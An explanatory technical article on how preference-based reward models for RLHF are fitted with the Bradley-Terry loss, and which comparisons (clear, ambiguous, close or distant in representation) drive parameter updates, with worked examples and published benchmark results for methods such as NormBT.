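# Which comparisons dominate the fitting of preference-based reward models

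## How does a reward model learn from comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward or score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. It is mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model after it has learned to predict text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to favour high-scoring responses. The reward model replaces human judges in this last step, so its errors affect what the language model learns.

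Most developers fit reward models to comparisons rather than to scores out of ten. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but can still easily pick the safer or more accurate of two answers. Each training record consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The label comes from human annotators, a language model instructed to judge, or both (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026).

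A comparison is clear if nearly all competent judges would agree on the winner, and ambiguous if they would split. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) gives two clear examples. In one, a user makes a harmful request; the chosen response refuses and the rejected response complies. In the other, both responses are almost identical code for the same task, but the rejected one contains a logical error that makes it useless. Two answers that Lambert uses to illustrate style make an ambiguous pair. A user asks how to sleep better. One answer is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a dark room, while the other is a page of headings and lists with a plan for tonight and habits for every day. Some judges would want the plan and others would find it tiresome. Once a judge has picked a winner, the sleep comparison is recorded in the same form as the refusal, with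 one response marked as chosen, the other as rejected, and no other information.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To turn such records into scores, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, credit Zermelo with introducing it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry with formalising it in 1952. Each competitor has a positive strength, and a competitor's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths: a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times in four. If r is the logarithm of the strength, the same rule reads

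P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ, or sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For reward models, A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and r is the score that the network returns. The reward gap d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and σ(d) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice.

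Fitting means looking for the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) that make all the recorded choices jointly as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor σ(d) per record. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each record then contributes the loss

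−log σ(d),

and training lowers the average of this quantity over the data.

| Reward gap d | Probability of the recorded choice | Odds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 1 to 55 | 4.02 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 55 to 1 | 0.02 |

Each extra point in the score gap multiplies the odds that the higher-scoring option is preferred by e, about 2.7. *Tournesol* (2021), which applies the model to comparisons of videos, describes the unit the same way, with one video scoring a point higher than another if it is e times as likely to get the better rating.

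The loss can also be written as log(1 + e^(−d)), which makes it easier to see how it behaves on each side of zero. When d is large and positive, the loss is close to e^(−d), so it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time d increases by one, but never reaches zero. When d is large and negative, meaning the model ranks the pair the wrong way round, the loss is close to −d, so it grows by about one each time d decreases by one.

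### Only differences count

Adding ten to every score leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so the probabilities and the loss don't change either. Zhao proves the slightly stronger result that adding a different constant for each prompt doesn't change the probability of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Such comparisons therefore constrain only the gaps between scores for the same prompt. If a reward model gives 5 to an answer about tax and 3 to a poem, data of this kind cannot establish that the tax answer is better, because the two were never compared.

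The same cancellation makes the simplest version of a reward model a familiar object. Suppose the network's internal description of each prompt and response, a list of numbers h called its features, stays fixed, and training adjusts only the final layer. That layer computes r = w·h + b: a weight for each feature, summed, plus a constant. For a recorded pair,

d = (w·h_chosen + b) − (w·h_rejected + b) = w·x, where x = h_chosen − h_rejected.

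The constant b cancels, leaving P = σ(w·x). This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from numerical inputs, with the feature difference x as the input and no intercept. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, trace this form to Springall, who in 1973 let a competitor's score depend linearly on measured characteristics. The outcome is always "chosen won" because x is by convention the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. Swapping the two responses reverses both the sign of x and the outcome, so the loss stays the same.

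Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, correctness (1 if correct, 0 if wrong) and length in hundreds of words, with weights 2 and 0.5. The chosen response is correct and 100 words long, and the rejected one is wrong and 300 words long. The feature difference x is (1, −2), so the reward gap is 2 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = 1, and the model assigns the recorded choice a probability of 73%. If both responses had been correct, the first entry of x would have been 0, and the pair would have provided no information about the weight on correctness, even if one response was clearly better for other reasons.

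### A table of scores and a shared function

Much of what statisticians know about the Bradley-Terry model comes from a setting without such features, where each competitor has its own number. Chess is the best-known case, and *Modelling Competitive Sports* (2017) interprets its Élő rating system as a learning algorithm for the model. Chatbot rankings work the same way. On the French platform Compar:IA, people vote between the answers of two language models, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) fits those votes by a logistic regression with one column per language model. Each column is +1 if its model is the first contestant, −1 if it is the second, and 0 otherwise. After the fit, the analysis shifts all the coefficients by the same amount so that they sum to zero, since the data don't determine their overall level.

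Such a table needs many games per player. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot arena with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses give only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings requires a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. A table of scores would fail here because each response would have only one win or one loss, the fit would push the two scores in every pair apart without limit, and a new response would have no score.

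A neural reward model avoids this because it scores all responses with one function instead of storing a number for each. Fang and colleagues point out that this shared function can predict preferences between responses that nobody has compared. It also means that a comparison between two pieces of tax advice moves parameters that score poems and code, whereas a game between two chess players directly affects only their own ratings and reaches other players through chains of common opponents. Hundreds of thousands of pairs therefore act on the same parameters, sometimes in agreement and sometimes against each other, so it isn't obvious which pairs determine the result.

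The logistic-regression description is exact only when the features are fixed. Ordinary training also updates the layers before the final one, so the features h change during training. Results for fixed features are still the best starting point because they can be derived exactly, but they hold only approximately for full training.

### Three quantities called "margin"

Papers on preference learning use the word "margin" for quantities that have little to do with each other. *ENCORE* (2025), a paper on reward models for safety, uses it for the reward gap d, which is the difference between the model's scores. This gap depends on the model and changes with every training step.

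Elsewhere the word refers to how much better people find the winner. A better name for that is preference strength. It exists before any model does, and researchers measure it by asking annotators for graded ratings or by counting how many of them agree.

In a third usage, the margin is a number m that a developer subtracts from d in the loss, giving −log σ(d − m), so that some pairs need a larger gap to reach the same loss. Lambert writes that the developers of the language model Llama 2 used this loss, and gives the example of a chosen response rated 5 and a rejected one rated 2, which makes the target margin 3.

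Preference strength, reward gap and target margin can differ widely for the same pair, as in the coding example from Xie and colleagues. Preference strength is high, since any programmer who spots the error will reject the broken version. The reward gap may be close to zero or negative, because the two texts are nearly the same and a network may represent them almost identically. The developer chooses the target margin, which is zero in the standard loss.

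The standard loss also can't use preference strength, because the usual label doesn't record it. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes. The two choices don't show which preference is stronger. Lambert reports that even when annotators give graded ratings, the most common practice is to reduce them to chosen and rejected, which discards useful information. As Kaufmann and colleagues observe, if a person strongly prefers A to C and only slightly prefers A to B, then B beats C, even though nobody compared them. The labels "A over C" and "A over B" alone don't imply this.

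The scores can still reflect the strength of a preference when judgments are repeated. Suppose a hundred annotators judge one pair and 73 of them prefer A. The best-fitting score gap for that pair alone is log(73/27), or about 1. If 98 prefer A, the gap is log(98/2), or about 3.9. Most datasets do not have a hundred judgments of the same pair, so the consistency has to come from similar pairs, through the model's shared parameters. Consistency is also an imperfect measure of strength. A hundred annotators may all slightly prefer a text without a typo to the same text with one, but the Bradley-Terry model can fit their unanimity only with a large gap.

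### What it would mean for some comparisons to dominate

The gradient, which is the adjustment that training computes from the loss, includes a factor 1 − σ(d). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of models that return a decision in a single pass, gives a common account of this factor's effect. Gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores and vanish as the model becomes confident, which the survey describes as "a form of implicit hard-example mining". One could easily infer the broader claim that reward models effectively ignore comparisons with an obvious winner and that the close calls determine the fit.

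The formula alone is not enough to justify that step. The factor depends on the model's reward gap, which can still be small for a pair that every human judge finds obvious. The formula also describes one moment of training, whereas the broader claim is about the finished model. Whether that claim holds depends on what "dominate" means, which has at least three reasonable readings.

A comparison can dominate the fitting of a reward model in three senses. Its push is the size of the change it makes to the parameters in a training step. This depends on the current scores, so it can be large early in training and small later. Its information is how far it narrows the range of plausible parameter values. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this depends on which two responses the judge saw and how predictable the verdict was, but not on which response won. Its influence is the change in the fitted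 model after removing the pair, changing its weight or reversing its label, and then refitting.

Suppose a chess grandmaster is rated four points above a novice, so the model expects the grandmaster to win 98% of their games. When the grandmaster wins, the result barely changes either rating. It also gives little information about the distance between the players, since a distance of six points would have predicted it about as well. If a clerk enters the result the wrong way round, the loss on that game rises from 0.02 to 4.02, and refitting the model may change both ratings a lot. Deleting a game can matter too, even a one-sided one. Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking requires a connected network of comparisons. If two chess clubs have met in only one game, removing it leaves no basis for ranking the members of one club against the members of the other.

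## How strongly does one comparison push the parameters during training?

Training changes a reward model's parameters in many small steps. In each step, the training program takes a batch of comparisons, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on each comparison, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss. The parameters affect the loss on a pair only through the reward gap d, so the push from each comparison is the product of how fast the loss changes with d and how fast d changes with the parameters.

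Start with the effect of the gap on the loss. The sigmoid has the convenient derivative σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), so

∂/∂d [−log σ(d)] = −σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) / σ(d) = −(1 − σ(d)).

The minus sign means that widening the gap lowers the loss. The error weight, 1 − σ(d), is the probability the model assigned to the outcome that did not occur. If the model assigned the chosen response a 73% probability of winning, the error weight is 0.27.

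The other factor is the effect of the parameters on the gap. Let ∇r be the list of rates at which a score r changes with each parameter. For the gap, ∇d = ∇r(chosen) − ∇r(rejected). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the product −(1 − σ(d)) ∇d. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, which means that the parameters change by

η (1 − σ(d)) ∇d,

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. Xie and colleagues write the gradient of a full neural reward model in this form. In a linear model with fixed features, ∇d is simply the feature difference x.

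The earlier reward model scores correctness and length with weights of 2 and 0.5. For a pair with x = (1, −2), the gap is 1 and the error weight is 0.27. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step changes the weights by 0.1 × 0.27 × (1, −2), to about 2.03 and 0.45, and the gap for this pair grows from 1 to 1.13. The weight on length falls by twice as much as the weight on correctness rises, even if the judge cared only about correctness, because the error weight scales every component of x by the same factor.

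### Which pairs have the largest error weight?

| Reward gap d | Model's ranking of the pair | Error weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | wrong, with high confidence | 0.98 |
| −2 | wrong | 0.88 |
| 0 | tied | 0.50 |
| 2 | right | 0.12 |
| 4 | right, with high confidence | 0.018 |

The weight falls steadily from 1 towards 0 as the gap d grows, so a tied pair has about half the weight of one that the model confidently ranks wrongly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* says that gradients are largest for pairs with similar scores, which is true only among pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training reward models with adaptive target margins, correctly states that the weight approaches 1 for badly misranked pairs and 0 for pairs with a large positive gap. Its loss includes a target margin m, which only moves the point where the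 weight is one half from d = 0 to d = m.

The slope of the sigmoid, σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), is easy to confuse with the error weight. Unlike the error weight, it peaks at a gap of zero. It is 0.25 for a tied pair and 0.018 for a gap of either 4 or −4. The slope measures how quickly the error weight changes as the gap changes, not how strongly a comparison pushes the parameters. It also governs the noise in training.

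The error weight is the probability of the outcome that did not occur, so the weights for a label and its reverse add up to 1. In the chess example, the grandmaster's win has a weight of 0.018, while the same result entered backwards has a weight of 0.98 and pushes the parameters the other way. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) derives that reversing a label changes the pair's gradient by the full gradient of its gap, however large the gap is. The derivation is for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same kind of loss to the language model itself, without a separate reward model. In the linear case, the push changes from (1 − σ(d))x to −σ(d)x, a difference of exactly x. A saturated pair therefore pushes weakly only if its label matches the model's prediction.

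The same identity implies that two judges with equal error rates can train a model differently if their mistakes fall on pairs with different gradients. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* offers this as a possible reason why a judge's accuracy on a fixed test set poorly predicts its usefulness in training, but does not measure how much of the discrepancy this explains.

The total push from a group of pairs depends on how many there are as well as on their weights. Suppose a batch contains 100 pairs whose feature differences all have the same length. Sixty have a gap of 4, and their error weights add up to 1.1; twenty-five have a gap of 1, with a total of 6.7; ten are tied, with a total of 5.0; and five are misranked with a gap of −2, with a total of 4.4. The twenty-five pairs that the model gets right by a small margin contribute the most, and the five misranked pairs contribute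 four times as much as the sixty that the model ranks confidently.

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had a language model label a set of pairs, trained a reward model on those labels, and plotted the training pairs in order of reward gap. The gaps ranged from large positive values to negative ones, where the reward model ranked the pair against its label. The paper gives two reasons for low and negative gaps. Some pairs contain no strong feature that the model has learned to reward, so their gaps should be close to zero and their error weights close to 0.5. In others, the features that the label favours conflict with stronger ones that the model learned from the rest of the data, which can make the gap negative and raise the weight above 0.5.

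When the researchers compared the language model's labels with human ones, agreement fell towards the negative end of the curve. Many of the pairs with the largest error weights after training therefore had wrong labels. The curve comes from one experiment and shows the gaps after training, not the gaps the pairs had when the reward model trained on them.

The push depends on the representation distance, which is the length of x, as well as on the error weight. Xie and colleagues grouped together pairs with nearly the same gap from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. Within each group, the gradients still grew with the representation distance.

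### Averaging over the judges

An error weight belongs to one recorded verdict. Another judge might have picked the other response, and the push would then have pointed the opposite way. To find the combined effect of many verdicts, fix two responses A and B and let x be A's features minus B's. Let p = σ(w·x) be the model's probability that A wins, and let q be the fraction of judges who prefer A. Leaving out the learning rate, a verdict for A pushes the parameters by (1 − p)x and a verdict for B pushes them by −px. The average push is

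q(1 − p)x − (1 − q)px = (q − p)x.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper on choosing which responses to show to judges, proves the equivalent result for DPO, with the difference between two gradients in place of x. On average, then, a pair pushes the parameters in proportion to the gap between the judges' preferences and the model's predictions, and how close the two scores are doesn't matter in itself.

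Developers usually start a new reward model by attaching an untrained scoring layer to a pretrained language model. If the weights in that layer are close to zero, all responses receive nearly the same score and p is about 0.5 for every pair. A clear pair with q = 0.98 then has an average push of 0.48x, roughly ten times the 0.05x of an ambiguous pair with q = 0.55.

At p = 0.5 every verdict has an error weight of 0.5, so this difference comes from how many verdicts cancel out. Out of a hundred verdicts on the clear pair, 98 push one way and two push the other, which leaves a net push of 48x. On the ambiguous pair, 55 push one way and 45 the other, which leaves 5x.

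In datasets with one verdict per pair, opposing pushes cancel across similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains a hundred questions like the one about sleeping better, each with a short answer and a long formatted plan, and the judges choose the plan 55 times. The pushes on the features that represent length and formatting will mostly cancel. If the dataset also has a hundred pairs in which a refusal beats compliance with a harmful request, their pushes will mostly add up. This is why pairs with a clear winner have the most influence early in training, even though the loss initially gives every pair the same weight.

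The argument applies to models that start without preferences. In one experiment, Li and colleagues instead continued training an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Such a model already ranks many clear pairs correctly, so p is close to q for those pairs and their average push is small from the beginning.

### Noise around the average

The push from a single verdict is either (1 − p)x or −px, which always differ by x. Its variance along x is q(1 − q) times the squared length of x, so it depends on how divided the judges are, not on the state of the model. The standard deviation is 0.14 times the length of x for the clear pair and 0.50 times for the ambiguous one.

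At the start of training, the average push from the clear pair is more than three times its standard deviation, so even one verdict will nearly always push the parameters in the right direction. For the ambiguous pair, the average push is only a tenth of the standard deviation. Over n verdicts, the total average push grows in proportion to n, while its standard deviation grows with the square root of n, so it takes about a hundred verdicts on ambiguous pairs like this one for the two to be equal.

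As the model learns, p approaches q and the average push shrinks to zero for both pairs. Feng and colleagues describe this end point for a model that can represent the judges' preferences exactly. At the correct parameters, the expected gradient is zero, and the remaining gradient noise scales with the label variance, which now equals p(1 − p). This variance is 0.02 for the clear pair and 0.25 for the ambiguous one, so most of the remaining noise comes from ambiguous pairs.

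On the clear pair, each of the 98 expected verdicts pushes the parameters with a weight of 0.02, and each of the two surprising verdicts pushes the opposite way with a weight of 0.98. Each side totals 1.96, so two surprising verdicts in a hundred are enough to stop the gap from growing. On the ambiguous pair, 55 verdicts with a weight of 0.45 balance 45 verdicts with a weight of 0.55, and each side totals nearly 25. The ambiguous pair therefore pushes the parameters about thirteen times as much as the clear pair, but its pushes cancel out on average.

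### From early to late training

To see what happens between these two stages, suppose the clear pair and the ambiguous pair depend on separate features, each with a feature difference of length 1. At every step, the parameters move by the average push, with a learning rate of 1.

| Step | p, clear pair | Average push, clear pair | p, ambiguous pair | Average push, ambiguous pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
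| 0 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.0002 |

The clear pair has the larger average push throughout. The ambiguous pair's reward gap only has to reach 0.2 to match the judges' preferences, and it gets close within a few steps. The clear pair's gap has to reach 3.9, and it grows more slowly as it approaches that value.

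By step 20, the ambiguous pairs supply most of the noise, but the clear pairs still supply most of the movement in a consistent direction. Sorting individual records by gradient size would wrongly suggest that the ambiguous pairs dominate, because the usual verdict on the clear pair has an error weight of 0.06, while a verdict on the ambiguous pair has a weight of 0.45 or 0.55.

This may explain why researchers draw opposite conclusions about the same loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* credits the loss with concentrating on hard examples, while Li and colleagues complain that models trained with it overfit easy examples and fail to separate similar responses. The first view follows from the error weights of individual records that the model already ranks correctly. The second is compatible with the average push, because consistent verdicts on easy pairs add up, unlike divided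 verdicts on hard ones. But Li and colleagues' main evidence is that their own method scores higher on benchmarks, which doesn't establish that overfitting to easy pairs caused the difference.

Real pairs also share features, so the model often can't match every win rate at once. Training then settles where the pushes from all pairs sum to zero, although many individual pairs still push in one direction or the other on average. This is consistent with the conflicting pairs Xu and colleagues describe, which keep pushing against the model's ranking while a larger number of pairs with smaller weights offsets them.

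### One or two passes through the data

The average push describes the effect of training on a pair many times, but reward models usually train on each pair only once or twice. Xie and colleagues trained all their models for one epoch (one pass through the data), and Li and colleagues trained theirs for two. With 80,000 pairs and batches of 256, one epoch takes about 310 steps. Each pair appears in only one of those steps, so its direct effect depends on the state of the model at that step.

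Two nearly identical clear pairs can have very different error weights, depending on when the program visits them. A pair visited at the start, when its gap is 0, has an error weight of 0.5. If the program visits the other near the end, after similar pairs have raised the gap to 4, its weight is 0.018, smaller by a factor of 28, even though both verdicts are equally obvious to people. Programs usually shuffle the data, so the order is usually random. The early pair isn't indispensable despite its larger push, because without it the next similar pair would have had a smaller gap and pushed harder.

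The learning rate also changes during the epoch. Xie and colleagues raised it over the first 3% of training and then lowered it along a cosine curve. If such a curve ends at zero, as it usually does, the learning rate 90% of the way through training is about 1/38 of the rate at 10%. This decline affects clear and ambiguous pairs equally, and it can outweigh the error weight. A pair the model confidently misranks late in training, with a weight of 0.98, moves the parameters only about a fifth as far as an early pair the model already ranks correctly by two points, if their gradients are otherwise equal. The falling rate also reduces the noise from ambiguous verdicts, because late pushes in either direction become small.

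A comparison's effect also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Xie and colleagues used gradient descent with a momentum of 0.9, which carries nine tenths of each movement over into the next step, so a pair keeps influencing the parameters after its batch has passed. Li and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's change by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. If all gradients shrink together as the model improves, the parameters therefore keep moving at a similar rate. A saturated pair still contributes little compared with a misranked pair in the same batch.

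First and second visits to a pair also differ in whether the model has already trained on that pair's verdict, which the error weight alone doesn't show. On the first visit, the model's probability p can't depend on the verdict, so the average push is (q − p)x. By the second visit, the first push has moved p towards the recorded choice. Suppose an ambiguous pair has p = q = 0.55 and its only judge chose B. Both visits push towards B, and only verdicts on similar pairs can offset them. Over many epochs, the fit would increasingly treat the pair as if every judge had chosen B.

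Accuracy curves give a rough estimate of how many pairs are still misranked when training first reaches them. Li and colleagues trained on 40,000 pairs and tracked accuracy on separate validation pairs. The existing methods they compared levelled off between 88% and 92%, while their own passed 90% before the middle of the first epoch. If new training pairs resemble the validation pairs, about one in ten has a negative gap once accuracy has levelled off, and its error weight is above 0.5. The other nine each have a weight below 0.5, but how far below can't be determined from accuracy. If their gaps are around 1, their weights total about 2.4, which is more than the misranked pair's weight. If their gaps are around 4, their weights total only about 0.16, and the misranked pair supplies most of the push.

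## Why can two equally wrong predictions produce unequal updates?

Two comparisons with the same reward gap have the same error weight, yet one can produce a parameter update many times larger than the other. The two clear examples from Xie and colleagues show why. One pairs a refusal with a harmful answer, and the other pairs correct code with nearly identical code that contains one logical error. Suppose a new reward model scores both pairs as ties, so each has an error weight of 0.5. The refusal and the harmful answer share little text, and the network represents them very differently, so it can raise one score without raising the other through many different parameter changes. The two programs have almost the same representation, so a change that raises the correct program's score raises the faulty one's by nearly as much, and the gap barely changes.

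For the final layer, the size of this effect is exact. The gap changes with w at the rate x, so the length of the gradient is

(1 − σ(d)) ‖x‖.

Here ‖x‖ is the representation distance, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of x. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*.

Suppose the distance is 10 for the refusal pair and 1 for the code pair. When the two responses within each pair have tied scores, the pairs' gradients have lengths of 5 and 0.5. If the model ranks the refusal pair correctly by one point and the code pair wrongly by one point, the error weights are 0.27 and 0.73, but the refusal pair's gradient is still almost four times as long. The effect on each pair's own gap differs even more, because a step on the final layer widens the gap by η(1 − σ(d))‖x‖². With a learning rate of 0.01,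 one step from a tie adds 0.5 to the refusal pair's gap and 0.005 to the code pair's.

Accounts of the loss often leave this factor out. *Think, then Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for video, describes the gradient's size as directly proportional to the error weight, which is true of the gradient with respect to the scores but not with respect to the parameters.

### The layers below the score

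Most of a reward model's parameters lie below the final layer, where distance gives only an upper bound. Let J be the matrix of rates at which a response's representation changes with the lower-layer parameters. The gradient for those parameters is

−(1 − σ(d)) (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀ w.

Xie and colleagues assume that J varies smoothly with the representation, so that the two matrices differ by at most L times the representation distance, for some constant L. The gradient over all the parameters then has a length of at most

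(1 − σ(d)) k‖x‖, where k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

Under this assumption, a very close pair can't have a large gradient, but a distant pair may still have a small one. The assumption could fail for some close pairs, because two programs with different text can have nearly the same representation while their matrices J could differ a lot.

The researchers therefore checked how closely distance correlates with the length of ∇d, which measures how fast the gap changes with all the parameters. The correlation was 0.93 for Google's small language model Gemma 2B. For Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, it was only 0.68 at the start of reward training, so a straight-line fit on distance would explain less than half of the variation in that length. The correlation rose to 0.93 after some training.

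Within narrow bands of reward gap, measured gradients still grew with distance, which is the best evidence that distance matters in practice. Among RewardBench's four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), Reasoning, which includes many pairs of programs, had both the smallest average distance and the smallest average gradient. The category comparison alone would be weak evidence, because categories can also differ in error weight.

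### Dividing the loss by the distance

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, called NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that falls as the distance rises:

−(μ / ‖x‖) log σ(d).

After each batch, the training program sets μ, a running mean of the distance, to 0.9 times its previous value plus 0.1 times the batch's average distance. A pair at the average distance therefore has a weight of about 1, while closer pairs have a higher weight and those further apart have a lower one. The program treats the weight as a constant when it calculates gradients, so the model can't lower its loss simply by moving representations further apart.

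With μ = 5, the two example pairs have the following gradients in the final layer.

| Pair | Reward gap | Distance | Gradient, standard loss | Gradient, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Code | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Refusal | 1 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Code | −1 | 1 | 0.7 | 3.7 |

With the weight applied, tied pairs produce equally large updates, and the misranked code pair produces a larger update than the correctly ranked refusal pair. The refusal pair's own gap still changes faster, because the effect on the gap depends on the square of the distance and the weight cancels only one factor of it.

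The experiments used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with two sets of 80,000 pairs: a random sample of Unified-Feedback, which merges several open datasets, and a curated set from the developer Skywork. The table shows RewardBench accuracy in percent, first with the standard loss and then with NormBT.

| Base model, training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
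| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 95.25 → 95.81 | 40.35 → 39.80 | 77.97 → 77.97 | 75.41 → 80.71 | 72.25 → 73.57 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 95.53 → 96.93 | 49.89 → 49.78 | 81.69 → 84.19 | 71.70 → 76.93 | 75.24 → 76.96 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 81.28 → 83.80 | 73.36 → 73.46 | 82.43 → 82.50 | 77.46 → 80.71 | 78.63 → 80.12 |
| Llama, Skywork | 86.03 → 83.80 | 78.29 → 78.73 | 89.86 → 88.78 | 67.05 → 74.60 | 80.31 → 81.48 |

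Reasoning improved by 3 to 8 points in all four settings. Changes in the other categories were mostly small, but Llama lost 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety with the Skywork data. The published average of 75.24 for Llama on Unified-Feedback seems to be an error, since the four categories average 74.70. The corrected average would make the overall gain 2.3 points instead of 1.7.

On Chat-Hard, the choice of training data affected accuracy far more than reweighting by distance did. Gemma's accuracy was about 40% with either loss, worse than guessing, although these pairs are further apart than the Reasoning pairs. Switching from Unified-Feedback to the Skywork data raised it by 33 points.

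Each result in the table comes from one training run, so the researchers also trained five models with each loss on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The Reasoning score rose from 65.34 to 70.50, a gain of 5.16 points with a reported uncertainty of 2.13. The overall average rose by 1.46 points, with an uncertainty of 0.61. The improvement in Reasoning is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

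Other results also suggest caution about Reasoning scores from single runs. When Xie and colleagues tested label smoothing, which trains the model towards a probability below 1 for each recorded choice, Gemma's Reasoning score fell from 75.41 to 72.28. They explain that smoothing weakens all updates, including the already weak ones from close pairs. Yet their Llama model improved slightly with smoothing, from 71.70 to 72.52. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), smoothing raised the Reasoning score of a Gemma 2B model trained on Unified-Feedback from 59.3 to 72.4. Because other changes in training can shift scores this much, it is hard to tell from the benchmark score alone whether a five-point gain is due to distance.

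The pairs on which the two Gemma models disagreed provide more direct support for the proposed mechanism. Xie and colleagues sorted these pairs by representation distance in the original language model, and NormBT's advantage was largest among the closest pairs, as the mechanism predicts. Several of the examples are programs that differ by a single argument or character.

Without the running mean, Gemma's average fell to 67.78, well below the 72.25 of the standard loss, and its Reasoning score fell to 65.04. The researchers attribute this to drift in the scale of the representations during training. The learning rate may also contribute. If a typical distance is 20, dividing each loss by its distance makes the average step about twenty times smaller, and the optimiser in these experiments doesn't correct for that.

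Gradient clipping, a standard technique that shortens unusually large steps without changing the balance between pairs in a batch, raised the Reasoning score to 77.96. This gain is nearly half of NormBT's in the same setting, so some of NormBT's benefit may come from steadier training. However, the gain from clipping is also small enough to be noise.

The researchers then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 402 candidate answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A larger reward model rated NormBT's picks higher, but it had been trained on all of Unified-Feedback, so its ratings are more a measure of agreement with that dataset than an independent measure of quality. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication or critique of NormBT.

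### Distances grow during training

A pair's representation distance also depends on when the pair comes up in training, because the layers below the final one keep changing. Hong and colleagues tracked these distances over one epoch in two three-billion-parameter models. The average distance and the spread of distances both grew, while the length of the final layer's weight vector w stayed close to its starting value of 1. The reward gap equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos ψ, where x is the difference between the two representations and ψ is the angle between w and x. If ‖w‖ hardly changes, training can widen the gap only by moving the representations apart or by turning x towards w.

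The growth in distance partly offsets the decline in error weights. Suppose the typical distance rises from 5 at the start of training to 20 near the end. A tied pair at the start has an error weight of 0.5 and a final-layer gradient of 2.5. A late pair that the model ranks correctly by two points has an error weight of only 0.12, but its gradient is still 2.4.

The distance between two responses also limits how small their error weight can get. With ‖w‖ = 1, the gap can't exceed the distance, so the code pair at distance 1 has a gap of at most 1 and an error weight of at least 0.27. Its gradient therefore stays at 0.27 or more until the network moves the two programs farther apart. The refusal pair at distance 10 can reach a gap of 4, where its gradient is only 0.18. The refusal pair's gradient starts at ten times the code pair's but can fall below it later, even though people find both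 verdicts obvious.

Hong and colleagues argue that the growing spread of representations makes reward models overconfident and less reliable on new data. Their remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a constant λ times the square of the batch's average score to the loss. They trained Llama 3.1 8B models on the Skywork data and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark that grades its pairs by difficulty. The responses in the hard pairs differ in subtle ways.

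| λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs and lowered it on easy ones, leaving the total almost unchanged. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the reward model is used. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy on hard pairs best predicted how well a language model performs after training with the reward model, while accuracy on easy pairs had almost no predictive value. NormBT caused a similar but smaller shift on RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 29.49% to 32.46% on hard pairs and fell from 84.59% to 83.81% on easy ones. With or without NormBT, the reward model chose the wrong response in about two thirds of the hard pairs.

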